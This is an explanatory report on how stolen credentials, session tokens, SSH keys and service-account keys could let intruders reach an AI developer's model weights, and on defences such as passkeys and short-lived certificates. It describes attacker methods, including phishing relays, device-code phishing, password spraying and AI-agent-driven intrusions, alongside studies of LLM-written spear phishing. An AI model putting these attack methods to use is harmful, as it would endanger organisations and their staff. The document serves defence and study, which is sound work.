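# Credential theft and identity compromise as routes into AI developer networks

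## How people and programs prove who they are inside an AI company

A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password or key. Credential theft is the copying of a credential to sign in as somebody else. Any organisation with computers has to guard against it, but an AI developer, meaning a company that trains its own large AI models, has an extra reason to do so because a few of its files would be extremely valuable to a thief.

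Those files hold the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, during and after training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer monitoring their use or enforcing its rules. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) ranks unreleased weights as "paramount to protect" among the company's research assets. In December 2023, Sella Nevo of the research organisation RAND argued in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that it was plausible that "within two years, these models will have significant national security importance". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might meet its threshold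 for critical cyber capability.

Weights are also unusually easy to steal whole. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights, which a thief can isolate as a single digital object, with a developer's know-how, which is spread over source code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A stolen chat account might reveal a good deal of know-how without exposing any of a model's weights.

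An intruder can get at model weights by exploiting a software flaw or by presenting a credential that works. The 2024 RAND report on securing model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, puts these in different categories. *Picking AI's Brain*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, summarizes the report's categories and lists "Compromising Existing Credentials" separately from "Running Unauthorized Code", which covers exploiting flaws whether or not a patch exists. A vendor can patch a software flaw, but a stolen password works because the login system is operating as designed, so somebody has to notice the theft and cancel the credential. An intruder can also combine the two methods by exploiting a flaw in a laptop's software to get the credentials stored on it.

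### The parts of an AI developer's network

Most staff work in corporate applications such as email, chat and shared documents. Engineers also use code repositories, which hold the source code for training and running models, often on an outside code host such as GitHub. A build system takes code from the repositories, tests it and installs it on other machines. To do this, it needs secrets, which are credentials that software uses rather than people, so an attacker who controls the build system can gain control of many other systems. For this reason, OpenAI restricts who may create or trigger its infrastructure build jobs. It also requires several people to approve code before the code enters the branch that the company deploys.

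The research cluster is the large group of machines used for training. In 2024, OpenAI said its cluster was built on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and used a program called Kubernetes to distribute the work. Training jobs write their checkpoints to separate storage, which OpenAI connects to the cluster over private links to reduce the storage's exposure to the internet. Serving machines load a copy of the weights and respond to users. OpenAI has since changed parts of this arrangement, and said in August 2026 that it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and cut back standing privileges.

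OpenAI gives only an outline. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the builders of Isambard-AI, gives more working detail. Isambard-AI is a British public supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia processors. It isn't a company network, but it does the same kind of work. Its login design has separate zones for access, management, data storage, computing and security monitoring. Only the access zone faces the internet directly, and no account has administrator rights across the whole system.

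### Who you are and what you may do

Authentication establishes who is asking. NIST's *Glossary*, from the US standards agency, defines it as a process in which someone proves possession and control of the authenticators (a password, say, or a security key) tied to an account. Authorization is the decision about what that account may do. Web servers even have different error codes for the two. Under the internet standard by Jones and Hardt (2012), *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, a server answers an expired or invalid token with error 401, and a valid token that lacks the necessary permission with error 403. (Error 401 carries the label "Unauthorized", which has confused people ever since.)

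A researcher can therefore be correctly signed in and still be unable to open the checkpoint storage. At OpenAI, an internal service called AccessManager handles access requests. Several people must approve access to storage that holds weights, and the grant expires after a set period unless someone renews it. The aim is least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its work requires. A thief who passes authentication gets whatever access the victim has at that moment. If the victim's grant has expired, the thief has to request a new one, which other people must approve.

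### One researcher's morning

This example follows an invented researcher at an invented AI developer. The credential lifetimes are real and come from the published settings of products and computing centres of the kind such a company might use.

An employee logs in through the identity provider, the service that checks who a user is and passes the result to other systems. With multi-factor authentication, she types her password and then gives a second proof, such as a one-time code from her phone. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require two distinct factors at the middle of three assurance levels, and a fingerprint counts only when used with a physical device. The password typically works until someone changes it, while the code works only once. A thief who has copied just the password can't complete the second step, provided the company requires that step everywhere users can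 log in. Phishing-resistant authentication, a login whose proof works only on the genuine site, also stops a fake login page from relaying both the password and the second proof. SecurityBrief US reported in 2026 that OpenAI protects its employees with physical security keys of this type.

Next she opens the company chat without typing a password. The chat application sends her browser to the identity provider, which already has a record of her login and returns an assertion, a statement with the details of that login. The application checks the assertion and lets her in. The same exchange happens when she opens the code host. This is called single sign-on because one login gives her access to both.

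Her browser now holds several session tokens, usually as cookies, one from the identity provider and one from each application. A session token is data that a system issues after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again at every click. The system checks that the token is genuine and hasn't expired, but it doesn't ask for the password or second factor again, so a thief with a working copy needs neither. An older NIST text, *B.6 Session Management*, rates session hijacking as damaging as an authentication failure.

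A copy of the identity provider's session token gives an attacker far more access than a copy of the chat token, which opens only chat. The identity provider's token can produce fresh assertions for every application the researcher may use, unless an application requires a new login. According to NIST's *Session Management*, the identity provider and the applications manage their sessions separately, so logging out of chat leaves the identity provider's session running.

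How long a stolen session token stays useful depends heavily on the product and its settings. NIST recommends ending sessions at its middle assurance level after 24 hours or one idle hour, whichever comes first, and at its top level after 12 hours or 15 idle minutes. The identity provider Okta sets a default of two hours, according to its *Enforce a limited session lifetime for all policies*, but its support instructions let administrators extend sessions to as much as 180 days. Microsoft's default is 24 hours without use, or 90 days without use for sessions that persist after the browser closes, according to its *Configurable token lifetimes*. Each use restarts Microsoft's clock and there is no overall maximum, so under these defaults a thief who keeps using a stolen token can keep it alive until something revokes it, though administrators can require more frequent logins.

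Later in the morning the researcher connects a coding assistant to her repositories. Her password would give the assistant full access to her account, so she uses an OAuth token, which lets one application act in another on a user's behalf. She approves the connection at the code host, which issues a token with a defined scope and duration. The assistant presents the token with each request, and the code host checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the request. Jones and Hardt call this kind a bearer token because "any party in possession of the token" can use it as fully as any other. A thief with a copy can therefore read, and perhaps change, whatever code the researcher opened to the assistant.

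GitHub issues such tokens with very different lifetimes. A token for an OAuth app is long-lived. GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* says that GitHub revokes it automatically if it goes unused for a year or if someone publishes it in a public repository. A token for a GitHub App expires after eight hours by default, but it comes with a refresh token that can be used to get new ones for six months. This makes the refresh token more valuable to a thief. Microsoft's *Refresh tokens* explains that an application can use a single Microsoft refresh token to get access tokens for any resource it has permission to use.

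Shorter-lived access tokens limit the damage from theft but are less convenient. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* rules out extending tokens from one hour to eight because staff could not cut off a thief until the eight hours were up. Logging out doesn't help, since an OAuth token can remain valid long after the user's session has ended. The same is true of a personal access token, which a researcher might create for her own scripts and which GitHub allows to last indefinitely.

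To start a training run, she logs in to the cluster over SSH, a protocol for logging in to a remote machine and running commands there. The traditional credential is a pair of SSH keys. The private key stays on her laptop, and an administrator places the matching public key in her account on the server. When someone connects, the server checks that they have the private key. According to NIST's *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)*, anyone who has that key can log in and act with the account's privileges. An ordinary key pair has no expiry date.

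Isambard-AI uses short-lived certificates to fix this. The user runs a small program that opens a browser, and after logging in there, receives a signed certificate for their key. The certificate is valid for 12 hours, according to *Log in (SSH and Clifton)*, the instructions from BriCS, the Bristol centre that runs the machine. Certificates for MLeRP, an Australian machine-learning platform, last 24 hours, according to its *SSH Credentials*. A thief needs both the private key and the certificate, and can log in with them only until the certificate expires. Expiry blocks new logins, but a connection that is already open could continue indefinitely. BriCS therefore forbids users to leave persistent sessions running on the login machines, and its staff may kill any they find.

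After a researcher submits a training job, it may run for weeks and must read data and write checkpoints the whole time, with nobody there to type a login code. The job therefore runs under a service account, an account used by a program instead of a person. The storage system checks the program's credential and then whether the service account is allowed to access the files.

A program may prove its identity with a service account key, which is a private key saved in a file. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys* compares possessing one to knowing a user's password, but a key is in some ways worse. Google Cloud warns that keys on developers' machines aren't subject to two-step verification and never expire automatically. A thief with a copy can read everything the service account can, possibly for years. Alternatively, the program can request short-lived tokens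 from the cloud as it runs, so that no key is stored. Google Cloud's tokens expire after one hour by default. The machine still needs protection, because an intruder who logs in with a stolen SSH key may be able to obtain the token of the service account attached to the machine.

Build systems have their own credentials. GitHub creates a token for each build job, and the token expires when the job ends. A deploy key, which gives a server access to a single repository, lasts until someone deletes it.

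| Credential | Holder | Typical lifetime | What a copy opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Employee | Until changed | Little, where every login needs a second factor |
| One-time code | Employee's phone or device | One use | One login, together with the password |
| Identity provider's session token | Browser | Two hours at Okta; 24 hours or 90 days idle at Microsoft | Every single sign-on application the user may enter |
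| Application's session token | Browser | Set by each application | That application |
| OAuth token | Connected application | Eight hours, or long-lived, at GitHub | Data within the approved scope |
| Refresh token | Connected application | Six months at GitHub; 90 days by default at Microsoft | New access tokens |
| Personal access token | User's scripts | Up to a year, or no expiry, at GitHub | Repositories within its permissions |
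| SSH key | Employee's laptop | Until removed | The user's account on the server |
| SSH certificate, with its private key | Employee's laptop | 12 hours at BriCS; 24 at MLeRP | The user's account on the cluster |
| Deploy key | Server | Until removed | One repository |
| Build-job token | Build job | Length of the job | The repository that runs the job |
| Service account key | Program, often in a file | No automatic expiry | Everything the service account may use |
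| Service account token | Running program | One hour at Google Cloud | The same, until it expires |
| API key for a model | Customer's program | Often until revoked | Use of the model, at the owner's expense |

### Why an API key does not contain the model

A leaked "OpenAI key" or "Anthropic key" almost never means that a model has leaked. An API key identifies a paying customer to the serving machines. The customer's program sends text along with the key, and the server checks the key, runs the text through the weights, and returns only the answer. The interface has no command for downloading the weights. A thief can run up the owner's bill and perhaps see data stored under the account. With enough answers, the thief could also train an imitation, but that would be a different model. Some customers no longer need to store an API key. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for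 Microsoft Azure* shows how a program can exchange its cloud identity for a short-lived token.

Losing a storage key is much more serious than losing an API key. Both may look like random characters in a settings file, but if the storage key opens the checkpoint storage, its holder can copy the model weights. Administrator access to the serving machines is similarly dangerous because those machines have to load the weights to answer requests. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposes to reduce this risk by keeping weights encrypted until they reach the graphics processor, so that an intruder who controlled the host computer or its storage would find only the encrypted copy there.

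## Judging how often stolen credentials are used, and by whom

No company can guard every credential equally well, so its security staff have to choose which thefts to plan for. They need a list of the ways attackers get in, and some idea of who uses each one and how often it works. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights is still a good source for the list. Security companies' annual reports have much newer figures on frequency, but they mostly describe victims that don't train AI models.

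### RAND's list of attacks and attackers

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that could help someone steal weights. Nevo's team included a vector if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that had never become public. The category "Compromising Existing Credentials" has four:

- "Social engineering" means tricking a person into handing over a credential or granting access.
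- "Password brute-forcing and cracking" covers guessing at a login page and working out passwords from a stolen database.
- "Exploitation of exposed credentials" is the use of a password or key that leaked earlier or that somebody left in the open.
- "Expanding illegitimate access (e.g., escalating privileges)" is the step from a weak account to a more powerful one.

Credentials also matter in RAND's other categories. "Access to secret material undermining a protocol" would include stealing the key a login system uses to sign its statements, since the thief could forge a login for anyone. "Alternative (less secure) authentication or access schemes" would include an old login page that doesn't require a second factor. In "Candidate placement", the intruder gets hired and the company issues the credentials.

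One real breach RAND cites is the 2022 theft of Microsoft source code by the criminal group Lapsus$. Microsoft traced it to a single compromised account, which it said had limited access. RAND also mentions the leaks of an AI model from Meta in 2023 and another from Mistral in 2024. Neither leak required a stolen credential, because people with legitimate access to copies passed them on.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", or OC, by the resources behind a single operation. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it.

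| Class | RAND's name for it | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person without security experience, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One security professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider |
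| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

After interviewing 32 experts, RAND's team scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class. RAND's five security levels, one for each class, draw on these scores. A score is a rough estimate of the chance that one operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if it doesn't reach them, so a high score for social engineering doesn't mean that the weights are likely to be stolen. If fifty groups try, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the chance for a single operation.

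The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary digital attacks, including those on credentials, but much less about what the strongest states can do. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Any count of known intrusions will therefore understate how often the most capable attackers attack.

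### How many intrusions start with a stolen login

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) is the 19th edition of the telecoms company's annual breach report, and covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Security Point Break (2026) reported that, among more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier, and through credential abuse in only 13%. Credential theft lost the top spot in Verizon's report for the first time, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Its share fell partly because Verizon now has a separate category for pretexting, in which an attacker deceives someone with an invented story.

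The 13% also covers only the first step of a breach. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that credential abuse occurred at some stage in 39% of breaches. The larger number matters more for someone protecting weights, because an intruder who breaks into a badly patched server still has to reach the checkpoint storage, and the easiest way is often to use credentials left on the server.

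*AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes a campaign of this kind, which the security company Kaspersky found at schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The attackers entered through a compromised database server and later installed a program that took its commands from an AI model. In less than an hour, the program moved between machines, copied credentials from several of them and exported a database. The attackers controlled the administrator accounts for the whole network within four days of installing the program.

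Verizon pools data from many contributors on incidents in 145 countries, so its percentages describe a very mixed group of victims. An AI developer that patches quickly and rents most of its machines from a cloud company could face a quite different mix of attacks.

Figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, fit such a company somewhat better. Across all of its 2025 investigations, exploited flaws were the most common way in for the sixth year in a row, at 32%. Voice phishing, in which the attacker telephones an employee or a help desk, came second at 11%, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reported that another 10% of intrusions began with access that an earlier intruder had already gained, and that email phishing had dropped to 6%.

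The order is very different for intrusions into cloud systems. SecurityWeek reported Mandiant's breakdown: voice phishing 23%, compromise of a third party 17%, stolen credentials 16%, email phishing 15%, insiders 14%, and exploited flaws 6%. Phishing and stolen credentials account for 54%, nine times the share of exploited flaws. Not all of that 54% is credential theft, since a phishing message can also deliver malware. Two criminal groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider, did much of the voice phishing, so a few arrests could change the percentages.

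Mandiant's sample has its own bias because it consists of the company's own investigations of targeted attacks (*Executive Edition*, 2026), and customers generally call in such a firm when they already suspect something serious. The overall percentages also exclude cases where investigators couldn't determine how the intruder got in. Someone who signs in with a valid password leaves fewer odd traces than someone who breaks a server, so credential theft may well be more common among the unexplained cases than among the explained ones.

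### Password spraying

An attacker who repeatedly guesses passwords for one account will soon lock it. Password spraying avoids this by trying a few common passwords against many accounts. Each attempt takes little effort, and almost all of them fail. The security company Huntress observed one campaign make more than 81 million login attempts between June 12 and June 26, 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Azure CLI Password Spray Hits at Least 78 Microsoft Accounts* (2026), it compromised at least 78 accounts at 64 organizations, or about one account per million attempts.

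Another campaign targeted more than 5,700 Microsoft 365 accounts at 28 organizations and got into seven, all of them service accounts that still had their default passwords (The Hacker News, *TeamFiltration Campaign Compromises Seven Microsoft 365 Accounts Using Default Passwords*, 2026). This matters to AI developers because a company can train its staff to pick good passwords and still forget the accounts that programs use. A service account may also have access to far more data than the average employee does.

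Spraying remains a threat despite such numbers, because the attacker needs only one account and loses little with each failure. States also use credentials stolen this way. Since August 2023, Microsoft has seen a network of hijacked devices spraying passwords at its customers. Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) linked the stolen credentials to a Chinese group. That group turned up again in October 2026.

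### Who goes after technology and AI companies

Financially motivated groups still outnumber espionage groups, but by less than before. According to Google Cloud, they made up 41% of the threat clusters (sets of related hacking activity) that Mandiant observed in 2025, down from 55%, while the share for espionage groups rose from 8% to 16%. These are shares of groups, not break-ins, so a gang that attacked many companies counts the same as one that attacked a single company.

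A June 2026 report by the security company CrowdStrike covers only the technology industry, for the year to the end of March. CrowdStrike found that both governments and criminals targeted technology more than any other sector, and that China-linked hackers were the biggest espionage threat to it. *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026), a Reuters story republished by Claims Journal, quotes CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers on an "AI arms race" that threatens the major AI labs and smaller, specialized model developers. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the findings as "vilification and smears".

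CrowdStrike named no victims, and its technology sector includes chipmakers, consultancies and ordinary software firms, so an AI developer can't infer from the finding how many of its peers had intruders, let alone how many of those intruders wanted weights. In April 2026 the White House accused China-based entities of large campaigns to distill American AI models. Distillation means training an imitation on a model's answers, which doesn't require access to the weights.

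CrowdStrike also reported that North Korean operatives use false identities to get remote IT jobs at technology companies, an example of what RAND calls "Candidate placement". Their employers pay them and give them working logins. CrowdStrike also found that hackers' advertisements offering access to companies they had already broken into rose by 30%. Buyers of such access don't need the skill to steal a credential, and a developer that finds a minor criminal in its network can't assume that a minor criminal will be the one to use the access.

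### Intruders who direct AI agents

In October 2026 two companies reported on Chinese groups that used ARTEX, a tool whose AI agents carry out break-ins with occasional human direction. ARTEX was open source, and its developer said it was meant for authorized security testing.

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-based espionage group that ran ARTEX on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, and on a second commercial model. The group targeted more than 200 organizations in the 11 days starting October 17. According to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026), CrowdStrike confirmed activity after entry at nine of them and saw password spraying or scanning for credentials at a dozen or more others. Fewer than one target in twenty therefore had a confirmed intrusion,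 but nine is a minimum because CrowdStrike could confirm only what it could see.

The agents worked quickly but used familiar methods. Against a Greek government body, the human operator supplied a 2022 export from the mail server containing authentication keys that the organization had apparently never replaced. Zorz reports that the agent used those keys to forge an administrator's token and read mailboxes. It then reached the internal network using connection settings from a user's sent mail and a key that the operator said came from a 2024 leak. At a pharmaceutical company, the agent combined an unsigned login assertion with a software flaw to escalate its access to an administrator account. Routine security maintenance, starting with replacing the keys, could have stopped the Greek attack at several points.

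Microsoft's report covers two separate episodes involving Storm-0940, a group it had linked to password spraying in 2024. In one, Kapko (2026) reported in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, the group made more than 151,000 login attempts on 327 accounts at eight organizations in the four days to October 14, and all of them failed. The spraying was hardly careful, since 48 of the accounts had more than 1,000 failures each and nearly 98% of the activity ended in a lockout.

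The next day the group turned to a cloud backup service run by ConnectWise, which sells IT management software. Customers had given the backup application extensive access to their Microsoft 365 data. Using the application's stolen credentials, the agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants (separate customer environments) at 2,900 attempts a minute. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes the result as abuse of application credentials across customers' environments. In some environments, the agents added their own credentials to keep their access, and changed privileged roles.

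The group reached 2,250 tenants, but Microsoft hasn't said how many of them it compromised. Microsoft did say that most of the wider campaign's targeting failed, but that the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations". In several cases this took less than three hours from the first targeting, according to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*. The group gained nothing from days of guessing passwords, but was able to use one supplier's credentials to get into customers that may have had excellent passwords themselves.

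Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 both target semiconductor companies, and Storm-0940 also targets technology and software companies. The two security companies' accounts, as reported, don't mention an AI developer among the victims or model weights among what was stolen. This is weak reassurance, because CrowdStrike considers Vapor Panda's campaign an extension of its usual work of gaining access to organizations, and a group like that may not decide what to take until it is inside.

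RAND's classes measure an attacker mainly by people, time and money, and these campaigns should change how a defender reads them. Testing every old leak against every login page used to take a lot of staff, but CrowdStrike says that ARTEX lets a small team pursue more targets than it could by hand. Its developer stopped publishing it in October, though anyone who had already downloaded the code could keep using it. An AI developer should now expect such testing from OC2 and OC3 attackers as well.

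The annual percentages are a reasonable way to decide which common attacks to tackle first. In a cloud-based company, those are attacks through phone calls, suppliers' access and stolen passwords. But the percentages are a poor reason to ignore a rare attack with very large consequences. The theft of a login system's signing key is not listed separately in the Verizon and Mandiant figures given here, yet a thief with that key could sign in as the researcher who requests access to the weights and then as each of the colleagues who must approve it.

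## Making sign-in resist phishing

Phishing uses a message or a fake page to trick someone into handing over a credential, approving a login or running a harmful program. A company can train its staff to recognize phishing, or change the login so that an employee who is tricked has nothing useful to give away. Most companies try both, but the evidence for changing the login is much stronger.

### How each second factor fails

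A one-time code stops a thief who has only a password, but not one who tricks the employee into entering the code on a fake login page and uses it right away. In July 2022, attackers texted employees of the internet company Cloudflare a link to a copy of its Okta login page. According to Cloudflare (2022), the page immediately sent whatever an employee typed to the attackers, who could enter the password on the real login page. At many companies the real page would then ask for a one-time code, so the fake page asked for one too. The attackers only had to enter that code before it expired.

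This kind of relay works equally well on codes from text messages and codes from apps. Texted codes have a further weakness, since an attacker who persuades a phone company to transfer the victim's number will receive the codes directly.

With a push prompt, the employee approves or denies the login on her phone instead of entering a code. An attacker who has her password can trigger one prompt after another until she taps "approve" by mistake or just to make them stop. Security staff call this push-prompt fatigue. Many products now use number matching, in which the employee must type a number from the login screen into her phone. She has no number to type if she isn't logging in, but if she is on a fake login page, the attacker can display the number there.

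More elaborate phishing kits automate the whole exchange. A relay site passes every message between the employee's browser and the real login page, so she completes a genuine login with whatever code or prompt the company requires. The real site then issues a session token, and the relay site keeps a copy.

Device-code phishing uses the genuine login page. Device-code login is meant for machines without a convenient browser, such as televisions and remote servers. The machine displays a short code, the user types it into the login page on a phone or laptop and signs in there, and the identity provider sends tokens to the machine. In the phishing version, the attacker starts the login and sends the code to the victim. Microsoft (2025) described such a campaign against targets that included governments and technology companies. It attributed the campaign to a group it calls Storm-2372, which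 it linked with moderate confidence to Russian interests. Because the victim is on Microsoft's real site, checking the address doesn't help, and a passkey will work normally and sign the attacker in.

Device codes normally expire after 15 minutes, which used to hinder attackers because a victim might not open the message for hours. In a 2026 campaign, Microsoft found attackers generating codes on demand to get around the limit. It connected the campaign to EvilTokens, a phishing kit offered as a service. Microsoft counted more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at 10,000 organizations, according to *EvilTokens Attack Hits 12,000 Microsoft 365 Inboxes* (Ticong, 2026).

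Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) announced in September that the company and its partners had disrupted the EvilTokens service, but device-code phishing continued. In November, one operation registered 468 rogue devices to 326 accounts at 305 organizations, according to ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026), which summarized findings by Huntress. A registered device keeps its access after the victim changes the password, so the defender has to delete the device too.

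### Why a passkey resists relay

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that a device creates for one site. The device can be a phone, a laptop or a security key, a small piece of hardware that plugs into a computer or communicates with it wirelessly. The login works like this:

1. At enrolment, the device creates a private key and a public key and ties them to the site's address. As with SSH, the site gets only the public key.
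2. When the employee signs in later, the site sends a challenge, which is a long random number that it uses only once.
3. The browser adds the address of the page that is actually open and asks the device for a key that belongs to that address.
4. The employee touches the device or unlocks it, and the device signs the challenge together with the address.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

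A relay site can pass along the real site's challenge, but it can't make the browser report a false address. At step 3 the browser looks for a key that belongs to the fake address and finds none. Even if the attacker obtained a signature, it would cover the fake address, and the real site would reject it at step 5. An old signature would also fail, because each login has a new challenge. The employee doesn't have to notice that the site is fake, and she has no code to read out to a stranger.

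Some passkeys sync between a person's devices through a cloud account, which is convenient when a phone breaks. But someone who takes over that account may be able to get the passkeys. Employees who can reach model weights should use security keys, or passkeys that can't leave the laptop that created them.

### Cloudflare, Twilio and the value of a second factor

The attackers who sent the Cloudflare texts also targeted Twilio, a communications company, which makes the 2022 campaign a rough natural experiment. At least 76 Cloudflare employees received the texts in under a minute, and three, about 4%, entered their passwords. The attackers tried to log in with those passwords but failed because every Cloudflare application required a security key.

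Twilio did much worse. Its *Incident Report* (2022) describes hundreds of texts to current and former employees, some of whom entered their credentials on fake Okta pages. The attackers used them to get into internal administrative tools and affected the accounts of 209 customers. They also got into the accounts of 93 users of Authy, Twilio's authentication app, and registered extra devices to those accounts. Twilio became aware of the intrusion on August 4, about three weeks after the texts began, and last saw unauthorized activity on August 9. It later distributed security keys to all its employees.

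Two companies are a small sample, and nobody assigned the security keys at random. Twilio hasn't said how many employees were tricked or what second factor they used. Cloudflare also had a security team on duty around the clock, which received the first reports within about a minute. The company sells security products, so it had a commercial reason to publicize what happened.

Cloudflare's login records are better evidence than the comparison, because they show attempts that had the correct password but failed at the security key check. Cloudflare's team identified the affected accounts by 23:26 and reset their passwords at 23:37, 47 minutes after the first reports. That response alone wouldn't have kept the attacker out, since someone relaying one-time codes would have been inside long before then. The fake page also had a later step that downloaded remote-control software, and a security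 key does little against an intruder who already controls the laptop. No employee reached that step.

Ordinary second factors are still far better than a password alone. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts that showed suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists at Microsoft, where the researchers work, reviewed a sample of sessions by hand, and the researchers used the results to estimate the compromise rate among all accounts. It was 1.0071% without multi-factor authentication and 0.0079% with it. The reduction in risk is therefore

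1 − 0.0079 / 1.0071 ≈ 99.2%.

Companies that turn on multi-factor authentication may also protect their accounts better in other ways, so the second factor may not be the only reason fewer of their accounts are compromised. Meyer and colleagues also examined 7,861 protected accounts whose leaked passwords attackers had definitely tried. The second factor stopped 98.56% of those attacks and failed on roughly 113 accounts. Texted codes failed 1.66% of the time, app codes 0.99% and push prompts 0.97%.

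An AI developer shouldn't expect to do as well as that, because it has to worry about attackers who target it specifically. In a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, which the Microsoft researchers cite, login challenges and second factors stopped every automated attack and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks.

### What training can do

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best trials of phishing training. UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees over eight months in 2023. It randomly assigned each employee to a control group or to one of four kinds of training. Employees in the training groups who clicked a link saw a lesson about phishing, while those in the control group saw only an error page.

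Phishing training lowered the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. After adjustment for the email and other factors, trained employees were 9.5% less likely to fail than untrained ones. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once.

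Over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later phishing test, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently someone had taken the annual security course and whether they clicked. The trial counted clicks, not typed passwords, so a real attacker would have collected fewer credentials than clicks.

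The hospital's emails were templates, but with AI an attacker can write a separate email for every employee with little effort. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 101 people recruited mainly around universities. The participants expected targeted marketing emails and didn't know that the researchers would track their clicks. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary phishing email, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails with some human help. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gave the same rates. Personalized emails worked well on these volunteers, but each group had only about 25 people, so one person's click moved the rate by about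 four percentage points. The trial was too small to show whether the AI or the experts wrote better emails.

A much larger trial produced less dramatic numbers. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) targeted 7,741 employees of a German university. Their software searched the web for each email address, compiled a profile and wrote a message, for about three cents per email. The personalized AI emails had a click rate of 10.0%, against about 4% for generic ones. A human expert who spent seven minutes on each target did better, fooling 24 of 99 people.

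The 10% may be an underestimate, because the university had warned everyone that a phishing exercise was coming and the attack used models small enough to run locally. The AI got 330 clicks with almost no labour, while the expert worked for nearly 12 hours to get 24.

Personalization may also make attacks harder to discover. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed AI-written phishing emails to 180 American workers and asked what they would do. Each added level of workplace detail raised the odds of saying "open the link" by 28%, although incorrect details made people suspicious. Among those who wouldn't click, reporting fell and deletion rose as the emails became more personal. Participants were answering a survey and knew the emails were fake, but the drop in reporting is worrying because Cloudflare's team first learned of its attack from employees' reports.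 Encouraging reports seems to me a better reason to run training than the small drop in clicks.

OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes targeted emails that a suspected China-based hacking group sent to the corporate and personal accounts of some OpenAI employees. The senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed help and attached a file containing malware that could take control of the recipient's computer. OpenAI learned of the campaign from a tip in May 2024 and found that its filters had kept the emails out of corporate inboxes. It didn't say whether the emails to personal accounts arrived. Security keys would not have blocked the attack, because it used no fake login page. OpenAI had to rely on filtering email and protecting devices.

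### Why one mistake is enough

Suppose an attacker emails 50 employees and each has a 2% chance of giving in. Both numbers are invented. The chance that nobody gives in is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%. The chance that at least one person does is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

If training made each employee 9.5% less likely to give in, as in San Diego, each person's chance would fall to 1.81%, and the attacker's chance of success would fall only to 60%. Halving each employee's original risk would still leave the attacker a 39% chance. The attacker's chance would fall to 5% only if each employee gave in to about one message in a thousand. The attacker can also try again, and after four rounds of emails at the original 2%, the chance of at least one success is 98%.

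The calculation treats each employee's decision as independent, which isn't quite right. A good email may fool several people for the same reason, and a quick report from one employee may protect the rest. But the attacker needs only one success, as with password spraying, so making the average employee slightly better at spotting phishing doesn't help much.

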